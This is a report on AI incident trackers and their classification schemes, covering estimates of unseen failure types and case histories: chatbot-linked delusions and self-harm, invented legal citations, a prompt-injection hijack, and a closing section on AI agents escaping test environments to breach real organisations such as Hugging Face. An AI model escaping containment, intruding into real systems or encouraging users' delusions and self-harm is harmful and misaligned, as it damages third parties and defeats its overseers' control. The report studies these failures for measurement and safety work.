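Here f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of incidents. Of the 200 incidents, 12 were the only example of their type, so an incident removed at random has a 6% chance of belonging to a type not found among the rest. The removed incident stands in for the next one to arrive, so 6% is also the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type. With so few rare types, the estimate is rough, and a 95% interval runs from about 1% to 11%.

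The 6% could represent one missing type or fifty very rare ones. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao, known as Chao1, gives a minimum for the total number of types:

S = S_seen + f₁²/(2f₂) = 30 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 42

S_seen is the number of types on the list and f₂ is the number seen twice. The formula follows from assuming that all the rare types are equally common. If each is expected to appear λ times, the numbers of types that appear zero, one and two times should be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice therefore gives the number not seen. But some rare types are rarer than others, and those are the easiest to miss, so 42 is a lower bound. The two results are consistent, since 12 missing types that share 6% of incidents would each account for about one incident in 200.

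#### Types are not species

Biologists disagree about how to separate species too, but an editor has much more freedom in separating failure types. If a second editor reads the same 200 reports and decides that four incidents in the larger groups are each a type of their own, there are now 34 types, 16 of them seen once. The Good–Turing estimate rises from 6% to 8%, and the Chao1 estimate rises from 42 types to about 55, although the reports are the same. An estimate is therefore only meaningful together with the rules for separating types.

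Coding habits can cause a worse error in the opposite direction. If coders must put every report into an existing category, new types disappear into old ones and few categories have only one case. If no category has only one case, Good–Turing estimates the chance of a new type as zero. The method would then give the lowest estimates for the schemes that hide the most new failures. To avoid this, the analyst should work from the narratives and have readers describe each failure in their own words before they see the list of categories.

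Mistakes in the data matter more than usual, because the results depend almost entirely on the rarest types. One mistyped code can create a type that seems to have occurred once. If the tracker stores two news articles about the same event as separate incidents, a type that occurred once is counted twice, and both estimates fall.

#### The next incident is not a random draw

Good–Turing estimation assumes that future incidents will come from the same mix as past ones. That is roughly true of butterflies in a forest over a few weeks, but not of products or software. No set of injury records from 2010 could have given a useful probability of injuries from hoverboards, which went on sale in 2015. At best, the method accounts for types that are already occurring but that nobody has recorded yet.

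An analyst can check how much this matters by hiding the most recent year of data. Suppose the method predicts from the older incidents that 6% of the hidden ones will be of new types, but the actual figure is 15%. This suggests that new types are arriving faster than they would if the mix of incidents had stayed the same. It could also mean that editors have begun to divide types more finely, so the same person should sort both periods by the same rules.

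The assumption is easier to satisfy in software testing. In fuzzing, a tester feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme has proposed treating fuzzing as a search for species and using Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal new behaviour. Unlike the editor of an incident tracker, the tester controls how the inputs are produced and can keep the method constant.

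### Estimating incidents that nobody has recorded

Capture–recapture estimates the number of incidents rather than the number of types. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish.

Two incident trackers can play the part of the two catches. Suppose that tracker A has 120 incidents from one year, tracker B has 80, and 24 are in both. Tracker A has 24 of B's 80 incidents, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all incidents, the total is:

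N = (120 × 80)/24 = 400

Together the two trackers list 176 different incidents (120 + 80 − 24), so 224 of the estimated 400 are missing from both. Because the overlap is so small, the 95% interval for the total is wide, about 280 to 500, even if every assumption is right.

The most doubtful assumption is that the trackers find incidents independently. Many trackers rely on the same news reports. Suppose there were 400 incidents but only 200 reached the news, and both trackers search only the news. If they otherwise work independently, A finds 120 of the 200, B finds 80, and they share 48. The formula then gives a total of 200, which is correct for incidents in the news but leaves out the other 200. The estimated number of incidents missed by both trackers is therefore 48, when the true number is 248.

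In the 2013 overdose records, the text search linked 65,062 deaths to drugs, the ICD codes linked 61,282, and 56,851 were on both lists. Capture–recapture would give a total of about 70,130, only 640 more than the two lists already contain. But both lists come from the same death certificates. If nobody tested for drugs and the doctor wrote only "heart failure", neither method could find the death. The estimate of missed deaths is small mainly because the two lists are so similar, and false matches in each list make it harder to interpret.

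Other errors push the estimate up. If tracker A specialises in self-driving cars and tracker B in chatbots, they will share few incidents however complete they are. Analysts may also undercount the shared incidents by failing to match two accounts of one event, perhaps because the dates or company names differ. If they recognise only 18 of the 24 shared incidents in the example, the estimate rises from 400 to 533.

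A third source can help, because the analyst can then see whether incidents in A are more likely than others to be in B. It helps most if it draws on different material, for example insurance claims or hospital records instead of news reports. Even with three sources, the analyst can't find an incident that appears in none of them, such as one that a company settled privately or that the victim never linked to the product.

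Software engineers have tried capture–recapture on defects too. Several reviewers separately inspect the same document or code, and the engineers use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many defects remain. The method's assumptions are easier to meet in this setting, because a manager can keep the reviewers apart and give them the same material. But some defects are harder for everyone to see, so reviewers tend to find the same easy ones, and the estimate again comes out too low.

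An estimate can still serve as a limit when its likely errors run in a known direction. If two trackers depend on the same newspapers, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum, provided the analyst has matched the shared incidents carefully. Finding out how far the real number exceeds that minimum requires a source that doesn't depend on newspaper coverage, such as a survey asking a random sample of companies or users what went wrong in the past year.

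## How AI incident trackers classify and revise their categories

The people who run AI incident trackers rely mostly on news coverage, because companies rarely report their own AI failures. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that AI developers and the organisations that use AI had each disclosed fewer than 5% of them. Journalists often don't know how a system worked or when it first caused harm. Editors therefore need rules for what counts as one incident, and coders have to classify failures whose causes they only partly know.

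### One set of records, several schemes

The AI Incident Database (AIID) stores the evidence about an incident separately from its editors' account of it. When someone submits a news article or a court filing, an editor saves the full text as a "report". The editor attaches the report to an existing incident or creates a new incident with its own number, date and short description. If the event later leads to a lawsuit, editors add articles about it as reports on the same incident.

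*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. An event qualifies only if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors should remove advertisements and menus from a saved report but leave its wording unchanged.

Classification is a separate step, and outside groups supply the schemes. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows three in use and assigns responsibility for them to their contributors. One comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

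| Scheme | What the coder decides | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | Whether harm occurred, nearly occurred or could occur; whether it was tangible; who suffered it and in what sector | Human annotators |
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | What the system was for, how it worked and which technical fault made it fail | People with technical knowledge |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Which kind of risk the incident belongs to; whether a person or an AI caused it, on purpose or not, before or after release | A language model |

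In the CSET scheme, tangible harm is observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm often depends on social norms, and coders may be unable to tell whether it happened or only could have. CSET's team refined the definitions and examples over several rounds. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced disagreement between coders but did not remove it, partly because coders bring their own cultural and personal experience to each case.

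The GMF scheme requires more investigation. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor illustrate it with the case of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The coder starts with the system's goal, translation, which is plain from the news reports. The coder then looks up earlier translation incidents, such as gender bias in Google Translate, to see which technologies and faults they involved.

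The reports on the arrest also mention that Facebook had switched to neural networks and that Arabic has many dialects, which makes it hard to translate. From this, the coder concludes that the system was a neural network and that it failed because of limited and unbalanced training data. The coder marks each conclusion as "known" or "potential", attaches the passages that support it and explains the reasoning. In early trials, coders used the two marks about equally often, so they were inferring roughly half of what they recorded.

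The GMF scheme also started without a fixed list of goals, methods or failures, so a coder who found a new kind of fault could create a tag for it without waiting for a proposal or release date. But two coders may give the same fault different names, and someone then has to merge the names before counting.

### Recoding is possible but slow

Because the AIID stores the full text of each report, anyone with a new scheme can apply it to even the oldest incidents. Earlier codes can stay as they are, so a new scheme doesn't interrupt an existing series of figures. The supporting passages in the GMF records make recoding easier because later coders can see what earlier ones relied on.

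Using several schemes takes more work because someone has to apply each one to every incident. The latest published counts seem to be from 2024, when 214 incidents had been classified under the CSET scheme and 188 under the GMF scheme. The database has grown a great deal since. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a project that has classified 1,600 AIID incidents. If nobody has classified more incidents under the two older schemes, they now cover about 13% and 12% of that number.

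Such small samples can also mislead. GMF coding began with roughly the first 12% of the database, so the codes mostly describe older AI systems. An analyst who used them to rank causes of failure would learn little about chatbots or image generators.

The MIT classifications avoid the shortage of coders because a language model reads the reports. The project also rates each incident's severity from 1 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, using a scale based on the CSET scheme. The whole database therefore has at least rough codes for both risk and harm, although the AI Incident Database still calls its description of the MIT scheme provisional.

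But the MIT categories are broad. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* puts the overwhelming majority of incidents in the domain for AI safety failures and limitations into one subdomain, "Lack of Capability or Robustness". In the domain for malicious use, 329 of 426 incidents (77%) are in the subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A model classifying a new kind of technical failure will probably choose "lack of capability", because it fits almost any system that did something wrong. That subdomain therefore works much like an "other" category, and its incident narratives are a good place to look for new types of failure.

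The AIID's editors also tag each incident with the people, organisations and systems involved, and they revise these tags as technology changes. The October 2026 guide expanded the vocabulary for AI agents and coding assistants. Editors who change an old incident for another reason don't have to research which systems it involved, but they add missing system tags when the evidence is already clear or during a planned audit. If the number of incidents tagged "AI agent systems" rises in 2027, some of the rise may come from better tagging. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers who count tagged organisations or systems to record the date they downloaded the data.

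### Hard cases and the rules they led to

#### Harm with no clear start

Some AI failures last for years, and a single date can describe them poorly. Paeth and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the algorithm became part of the decisions. It is also unclear when the incident ended, because many children went into foster care and families had severe debts.

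The editors date an incident by the harmful event if there was one, and otherwise by the earliest documented harm. If neither date is available, they use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation or, failing that, of the first public report of harm. They use the publication date of the main source only as a last resort.

This rule gives every incident a date, but the dates don't all mark the same kind of event. An analyst who treats the earliest AIID date as a failure type's first occurrence might be using the day someone filed a lawsuit, perhaps years after the harm began. Editors are supposed to explain such a choice in a note, so the analyst should read the notes first.

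#### The same failure many times over

A translation program can produce the same kind of insulting translation for thousands of people, and a chatbot with millions of users can repeat one false claim many times a day. Giving each case its own number would overwhelm the editors, so in 2022 members of the AIID team proposed recording such cases as "variants". A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm.

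The 2026 guide applies this strictly. If the system involved is unknown or the mechanism differs, the editor should normally link the two incidents as "related" instead of merging them. Editors can also give a repeated event its own number when merging it would hide differences in the people, places or official responses involved.

The number of recorded incidents is therefore a poor measure of how often something goes wrong, especially for widely used products. Two types of failure might each have ten recorded incidents, even though one has happened ten times and the other ten thousand. It is also hard to estimate from these counts how quickly a failure is becoming more common, because editors may record later cases as variants or not at all.

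Disinformation campaigns are a related problem because news reports often describe a whole campaign without separating its parts. Under the current rules, a campaign and a single event within it can each have their own incident number if both are useful to look up. For example, the database has one incident for a deepfake that targeted Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, and another for Russia's wider use of AI against Western support for Ukraine. Someone who adds up these incidents may count the same event twice.

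#### Harm spread over society

Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which reportedly showed election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. No single viewer was clearly harmed, but the effect on public debate may have been serious. In 2024 the editors chose to include such cases, though they conceded that these were probably the hardest to analyse and compare.

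The 2026 guide to the AI Incident Database (AIID) defines incidents more narrowly. A study that finds a statistical pattern but no identifiable events now counts as an "issue", the AIID's term for a hazard that has not yet led to a qualifying incident. It remains an issue until someone identifies the events behind the pattern. This makes incidents easier to compare, but it removes diffuse harms from the incident count. A drop in recorded incidents of this kind after October 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that recommendation algorithms had improved.

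Early warnings often count as issues too. Atherton and McGregor classify a security demonstration as an issue unless someone exploits the flaw or a real target comes close to harm. The 2022 preprint on prompt injection would therefore have been an issue on its own, and could have become part of an incident only after Twitter users hijacked the Remoteli.io bot. An analyst looking for new failure types should search the issues as well as the incidents.

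### Admitting a new scheme

AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) lists what a group must do to have its scheme included. The policy appears on a test copy of the database's website, and the live site's footer doesn't link to it, so it may not be in force. It expects a new scheme to:

- deal with failures, hazards or incidents that are in the database, without largely duplicating an existing scheme
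- come from people with relevant expertise who document how they developed the categories, preferably with peer review
- have definitions clear enough to settle disputes, and a manageable number of categories
- describe incidents without political bias, blame or promotion of a product
- use the database's open licence
- be available in a machine-readable format, with a unique identifier for each category

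The policy also favours groups that have already applied their scheme to the relevant old incidents and will maintain it and keep applying it to new ones. This is a sensible response to the gaps in the CSET and GMF codes, but a small team that has spotted one new type of failure might have to read hundreds of incidents to get its categories into the database. A language model could now do much of that reading, as one did for the MIT scheme.

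These conditions apply to whole schemes. If a failure doesn't fit any CSET category, only CSET can add one, and the AIID's editors can't set a deadline for doing so. The separation lets several schemes coexist, but it also means nobody at the database is responsible for noticing when all of them lack the same category.

### The OECD monitor, AIAAIC and the MIT repository

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects incidents automatically from news media around the world and updates in near real time. AIAAIC and the AIID depend on public contributions that people then review. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) took one news article for each entry in all three trackers and used a language model to extract what people or organisations did in response.

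| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How entries are chosen | Human review | Human review | Software |
| Entries in the study | 1,200 | 1,478 | 7,027 |
| Entries from which the model extracted no response | 64 (5%) | 260 (18%) | 2,479 (35%) |

The last row may show a drawback of automation. The model was supposed to return nothing if an article didn't describe an AI incident or didn't mention a response. The OECD monitor's higher share in this row could mean that its software picks up more articles that aren't about incidents, or more short early reports published before anyone had responded. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

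*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) excludes the OECD monitor because the monitor selects incidents automatically and defines them broadly. The research required single events that a person had checked. For spotting new kinds of failure, however, a tracker that includes too much may be more useful than one that includes too little, provided someone can read the extra entries.

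The trackers also use different definitions. AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public, which suits a data leak better than a slow decline in the quality of online information. Li and colleagues point out that harms without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in either AIAAIC or the AIID. In 2024, the OECD published definitions that separate incidents from hazards. That year, the AIID's editors said they would align their "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but their October 2026 guide still uses "issues".

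AIAAIC records each system's sector, technology and purpose, along with the ethical issues and harms. Its harm categories come from a 2024 taxonomy whose developers drew on earlier literature and case analysis, then tested it on real incidents. Contributors don't always use the terms consistently. The OECD monitor's fields include the economic context, the AI model and its data, and the effects on people and the environment.

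The MIT AI Risk Repository takes its categories from published frameworks that list AI risks. Its researchers sort these risks into domains, and they add a risk when someone has written about it, whether or not it has caused an incident. They issued updates in December 2024 and April 2025. Version 4, released on 4 December 2025, added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now gives a total of more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks.

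Most of this growth is at the lowest level. The broad scheme that the language model applies to incidents still has seven domains, and its subdomains have increased from 23 to 24. In 2026 the AIID's taxonomy page still listed 23. The MIT tracker sorts incidents into all 24, so anyone comparing the two sites needs to know which version produced each code.

Drawing on published lists can eliminate the classification lag, since a category may exist before the first incident. It doesn't help with failures that no researcher expected, which someone has to find by starting with the incidents.

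### What older schemes missed

Li's team sorted 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC that involved generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They began with a list of harms merged from two earlier taxonomies and revised it when an incident didn't fit.

The final taxonomy has 41 harms, but only one, "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from all the earlier work they reviewed. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-generated stories that they closed their online submission pages. This harm appears in 26 incidents, about 5% of the total. Earlier taxonomies covered the long-term loss of human creativity, but not the immediate burden on editors who have to sort human-written submissions from AI-generated ones.

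The categories for causes changed more than those for harms. The team started from a list of engineering failures and found that it left out many incidents in which the system worked as designed. They added categories for how people use AI, and malicious use alone accounted for 198 incidents, or 40%. The GMF scheme has a similar gap. It covers technical causes, so it is little help in classifying a deepfake that a fraudster made with a working image generator.

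*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* sorts the privacy and ethics incidents that AIAAIC listed for 2023 and 2024 into 13 types. It separates reusing personal data to train a model from reusing it to run an AI feature, whereas earlier work had treated such reuse mainly as a training problem. In one incident of the second kind, a police force secretly tested analytics software on citizens' records. The two kinds were about equally common. The split passes the remedy test because a company can prevent the first when it collects training data and the second when it decides how to deploy the product.

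The same study gives a rare measure of how many relevant reports a tracker's labels miss. The researchers downloaded 622 AIAAIC reports and selected the 210 that carried a privacy or ethics label. They checked 20 of the others at random, and 12 also met their definitions. If that share holds for all 412 reports without those labels, about 250 more belonged in the study (95% interval roughly 160 to 320). The labels may therefore cover fewer than half of the relevant reports. The researchers used only the labelled reports because the others showed similar patterns, which is reasonable for building categories but not for counting cases.

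#### Four kinds of response

Popchanovska's team studied what people do after an AI failure. They began with another MIT scheme, which sorts 831 measures for reducing AI risks, drawn from 13 published frameworks, into 23 subcategories. A language model extracted the responses from 9,705 articles and drafted categories from them in batches. The researchers then compared the drafts with the MIT scheme by hand. They added nine subcategories, seven of them in four new categories.

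| New category | Example from the articles |
|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the data protection authority |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Two lawyers and their firm had to pay a fine for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for a refund policy that its chatbot had made up |
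| Avoidance and denial | A company executive publicly dismissed a protest |

Between 53% and 62% of the classified entries in each tracker had at least one response from the four new categories. MIT's list leaves out a lot for one drawn from 13 frameworks, partly because it covers planned steps an organisation can take to reduce a risk, which excludes denials and lawsuits by outsiders. News coverage also inflates the share, because journalists are more likely to hear about a fine than about an engineer retraining a model.

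Some of the additions subdivide old categories. The nine new subcategories account for 37% of all labels in the AIID entries, but nearly a third of those labels are for "incident investigation", which MIT's list partly covered under testing and incident response. The team acknowledges such overlaps. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the MIT list did not fully describe real responses than that its developers had overlooked common ways to reduce risk.

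#### How well the coders agreed

In the two smaller studies, pairs of researchers coded incidents independently and then discussed every disagreement until they agreed. Li and colleagues first trained on a random 10% of their incidents. Neither study reports how often the coders agreed before the discussions, so it is unclear whether two new coders using the same definitions would identify the same 26 cases of "overburdening ecosystems".

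Li's coders also assumed the worst when a report was unclear. When a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong. This makes incidents easier to categorize, but it means some of the harms in their figures may not have happened.

Popchanovska and colleagues measured agreement between two people who labelled 300 entries without seeing each other's choices or the model's. Their kappa was 0.76, which counts as substantial agreement, but they chose exactly the same set of labels for only 27% of the entries, since each entry could have up to five. The model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.88.

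These results support using the model's labels for totals over thousands of entries. They don't show that the model found every response, because the two people worked from its list of extracted actions rather than the articles. To check the extraction, the team had a different language model compare 375 extracted statements with their sources, and it rated 87% as faithful. Most of the unfaithful statements left out a qualification or the name of whoever had made a claim, so an alleged response could be recorded as fact.

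## How long new kinds of AI failure have waited to be counted

Prompt injection left more complete dated records than most AI failures do, but three other types of failure can still be dated roughly: delusions and self-harm linked to long chatbot conversations, invented citations in court filings, and AI agents that entered real companies' systems during tests.

### Delusions and self-harm after long chatbot conversations

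Some people who talk to a chatbot for weeks develop false beliefs that it encouraged, or harm themselves after it responds badly to their suicidal thoughts. Journalists often call the first problem "AI psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis.

The earliest well-documented case dates from 25 December 2021, when Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, and the chatbot had encouraged him. The public learned of the messages only at his sentencing hearing in July 2023. The Belgian newspaper *La Libre* had already reported another case on 28 March 2023, in which a man killed himself after spending six weeks talking to a chatbot on the app Chai, largely about climate change.

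The first medical warning followed in August 2023, when the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial titled *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?* He argued that the contradiction between how human a chatbot seems and the user's knowledge that it isn't a person could feed delusions. This was a prediction, and his examples were hypothetical. Two years later he published a follow-up, subtitled *From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*, after users and worried relatives had written to him.

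In the meantime, most of the evidence came from families and reporters. The mother of a 14-year-old boy sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, and the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025. Detailed clinical reports of patients with no earlier psychosis began to appear only in late 2025.

OpenAI published the first figures from a developer on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

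These were the first substantial numbers, and they came 31 months after the report in *La Libre*. They don't measure harm, because many of these users would have been ill anyway, and the conversations may have helped some of them. OpenAI also chose the definitions, and it warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

Østergaard and two colleagues tried another method, which researchers had used for scooter injuries. They searched the notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have done harm, often by strengthening delusions. The true number is probably higher, because psychiatrists who didn't ask about chatbot use would not have recorded it.

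#### Where these cases go now

Neither ICD-10 nor ICD-11 appears to have a code for delusions or self-harm linked to a chatbot. A doctor would record a delusional disorder or the method of self-harm, and neither code would show that a chatbot was involved. Leaving the chatbot out of the diagnosis may be right, since patients had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed, and psychiatrists don't yet know whether this is a new illness or an old one with new content. A second code for the circumstances would be enough to count the cases without settling that question.

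The case for a category is stronger in AI incident trackers, because the developer has a distinct remedy, which is to change how the chatbot behaves in long conversations. Since August 2024, the MIT scheme has had a subdomain called "Overreliance and unsafe use", which fits many of these incidents. It also covers people who trust a chatbot's bad advice on other subjects, so its total is a poor measure of delusions. Atherton and McGregor name psychological injury as one of the effects that can turn a harmful chatbot response into an incident. But their October 2026 list of new vocabulary covers AI agents, coding assistants and synthetic media, and omits delusions and self-harm.

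A related official count will begin in California in July 2027, when a 2025 state law, SB 243, starts requiring companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. The count won't cover delusions. It also measures how often a chatbot gave the recommended response, so a company with a careful product could report a higher number than one whose chatbot ignored users' distress.

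By December 2026, this failure type had gone more than 44 months without its own category, counting from *La Libre*'s report, or nearly five years, counting from Chail's arrest.

### Invented citations in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer in New York used ChatGPT to research an injury claim and submitted a brief citing cases that did not exist. The airline's lawyers pointed this out in a March 2023 filing, according to Fortune (2023). The judge issued an order about it on 4 May and fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm $5,000 on 22 June.

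Sources disagree on the date of even this famous case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 541* uses 4 May, the date of the order, while Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* uses 22 June, the date of the fine. Under the AI Incident Database's current guide, the date should be the day the lawyer filed the brief.

By Charlotin's dates, at least two cases came before the New York one. An Australian court rejected a man's "fictitious" authorities on 8 May 2023, although it only suspected that he had used a chatbot. A Brazilian decision from April 2023 concerned a fable that a lawyer had written with ChatGPT, so it's debatable whether it is the same type of failure.

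The general trackers did record such cases. *Incident 541* has 58 reports, but its only classification, which a language model assigned, is "False or misleading information", which also covers false news and bad medical advice. The OECD monitor included a similar case, *Chicago Housing Authority Lawyers Cite Fake AI-Generated Case in Court Filing* (2025), as a violation of human rights or legal obligations. Both choices are defensible, but neither category could show how many lawyers had filed invented cases.

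#### One researcher's list

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a dedicated list in April 2025, about 25 months after the airline's lawyers raised the alarm, and it has grown quickly. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he was discussing the limits of language models in law when he realised there was little data on the problem.

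| Date | Cases on the list |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Willison (2025) noted that 20 of the first 116 cases were from May 2025. The other 96 had therefore accumulated earlier, mostly while nobody was keeping a dedicated count. In 2023, Willison had assumed that publicity around the New York case would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that about 90% of the 712 decisions known by the end of 2025 were from that year.

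More recently the numbers seem to have fallen. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models.

He may be right, but part of the decline could be due to cases being added late. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390. Adding the 712 cases known in December 2025 gives 2,102, which is 232 fewer than the total in November. The simplest explanation is that Charlotin has since found a couple of hundred older cases. If so, he will also find more from the autumn of 2026, and the figures for the latest quarters will rise. A fairer comparison would use the number of cases known the same length of time after each quarter ended.

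#### What a single-type list can do

A general tracker has to describe chatbots, cars and deepfakes in the same fields. Charlotin tracks only one kind of failure, so he can record who used the AI, which tool they used, what the court did about it, and how many citations had each type of error. For the New York case, he lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. If AI models stop inventing cases but continue to misdescribe real ones, his data could show the change, but a tracker that files both errors under misinformation would not.

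The detail also lets other people answer questions that Charlotin didn't ask. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used the list to study the lawyers involved and found that about half of them practised alone.

A bigger advantage is that Charlotin collects court decisions, through referrals and targeted searches, while general trackers depend heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database has a tag for the kind of system involved, *AI-assisted legal drafting systems*, and the tag's page shows at least 13 incidents. Several concern prominent law firms, which reporters are likely to write about. The New York case is not among the 13, all of which have incident numbers above 1550, so the tag seems to have come into use only around 2026. The tag also covers other failures, such as a draft conviction that a Colombian court apparently wrote with AI before the trial ended.

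Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). It suggests that news coverage leaves out many cases involving people who represent themselves. Lee provisionally puts 64% of his entries in that category and only 18% in the one for lawyers. He knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and had 100 entries by October 2026. Some entries are only suspected or disputed, and one judgment can have more than one entry.

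Single-type lists have weaknesses too. They can't be used to discover a new kind of failure, because somebody must already know about the failure to list it. Each of these two depends largely on one person's spare time. Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so he misses errors that nobody noticed or that lawyers corrected before a judge wrote about them.

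The gap between the legal AI errors that occur and those that courts record could be large. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which specialised legal tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. Most of those errors presumably never reach a court.

The two list-keepers also disagree about how serious the problem is. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered, while Lee says he was wrong to expect that better technology would have largely solved the problem by now. Neither can calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. Courts don't appear to publish a count, and the general trackers still had no category for this failure in December 2026, so anyone who wants a figure has to use one of the private lists.

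### AI agents that entered real systems during tests

Before releasing a model, AI developers test whether it can break into computers, to learn how dangerous it might be. The targets are supposed to be imitations in an environment cut off from the internet. In July 2026, developers began to disclose that some AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, had reached real organisations during these tests.

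| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the first three incidents that Anthropic disclosed |
| 11 July | Estimated date of an intrusion by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its old test records and finds three incidents |
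| 30 July | Anthropic discloses them |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes an assessment that covers a fourth |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* gives the dates for Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates for Anthropic's review. Meta and Google later confirmed their own incidents, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

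The real starting date may be earlier than April. The fourth Anthropic incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in February 2026, so the incident probably happened before the release. As with prompt injection, people found an earlier first case once they began looking for it.

#### How the trackers classified them

The AI Incident Database recorded these cases quickly. Its Japanese page on the OpenAI case, AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* (2026), shows that an editor created the record on 22 July, one day after OpenAI's statement. Anthropic's first three incidents had records by 7 August, eight days after the company's post. Anthropic had not said when each incident happened, so the editor dated all three 30 July, the day of the post, and explained why in a note in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026).

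The pages for these cases show tags for "AI agent systems" and "Large language models" but no classification under any of the database's schemes. The tags describe the technology rather than the failure, so a search for "AI agent systems" would also return a case in which an agent deleted a customer's files.

The OECD monitor's software assigned categories inconsistently. It gave the OpenAI and Anthropic cases the same harm types (economic or property harm, and reputational harm) but different reasons and task descriptions.

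| | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm in the explanation | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Harm to property and security breaches |
| Task of the AI system | Goal-driven organisation; reasoning and planning | Event or anomaly detection |

The first column comes from OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and the second from OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). "Event or anomaly detection" normally means spotting something unusual, such as a fraudulent payment. Anthropic's models had the opposite job, so the word "cybersecurity" or something like it probably caused the software's mistake. Someone who searched by task for incidents like the one at Hugging Face would not find Anthropic's.

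The total is also hard to interpret because the monitor's entries don't match events one to one. It has at least three more entries about the OpenAI intrusion, making at least four in all: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*. Anthropic's three incidents share two entries, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, from the day of the disclosure, and another from September. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the OpenAI intrusion and three for the Anthropic incidents.

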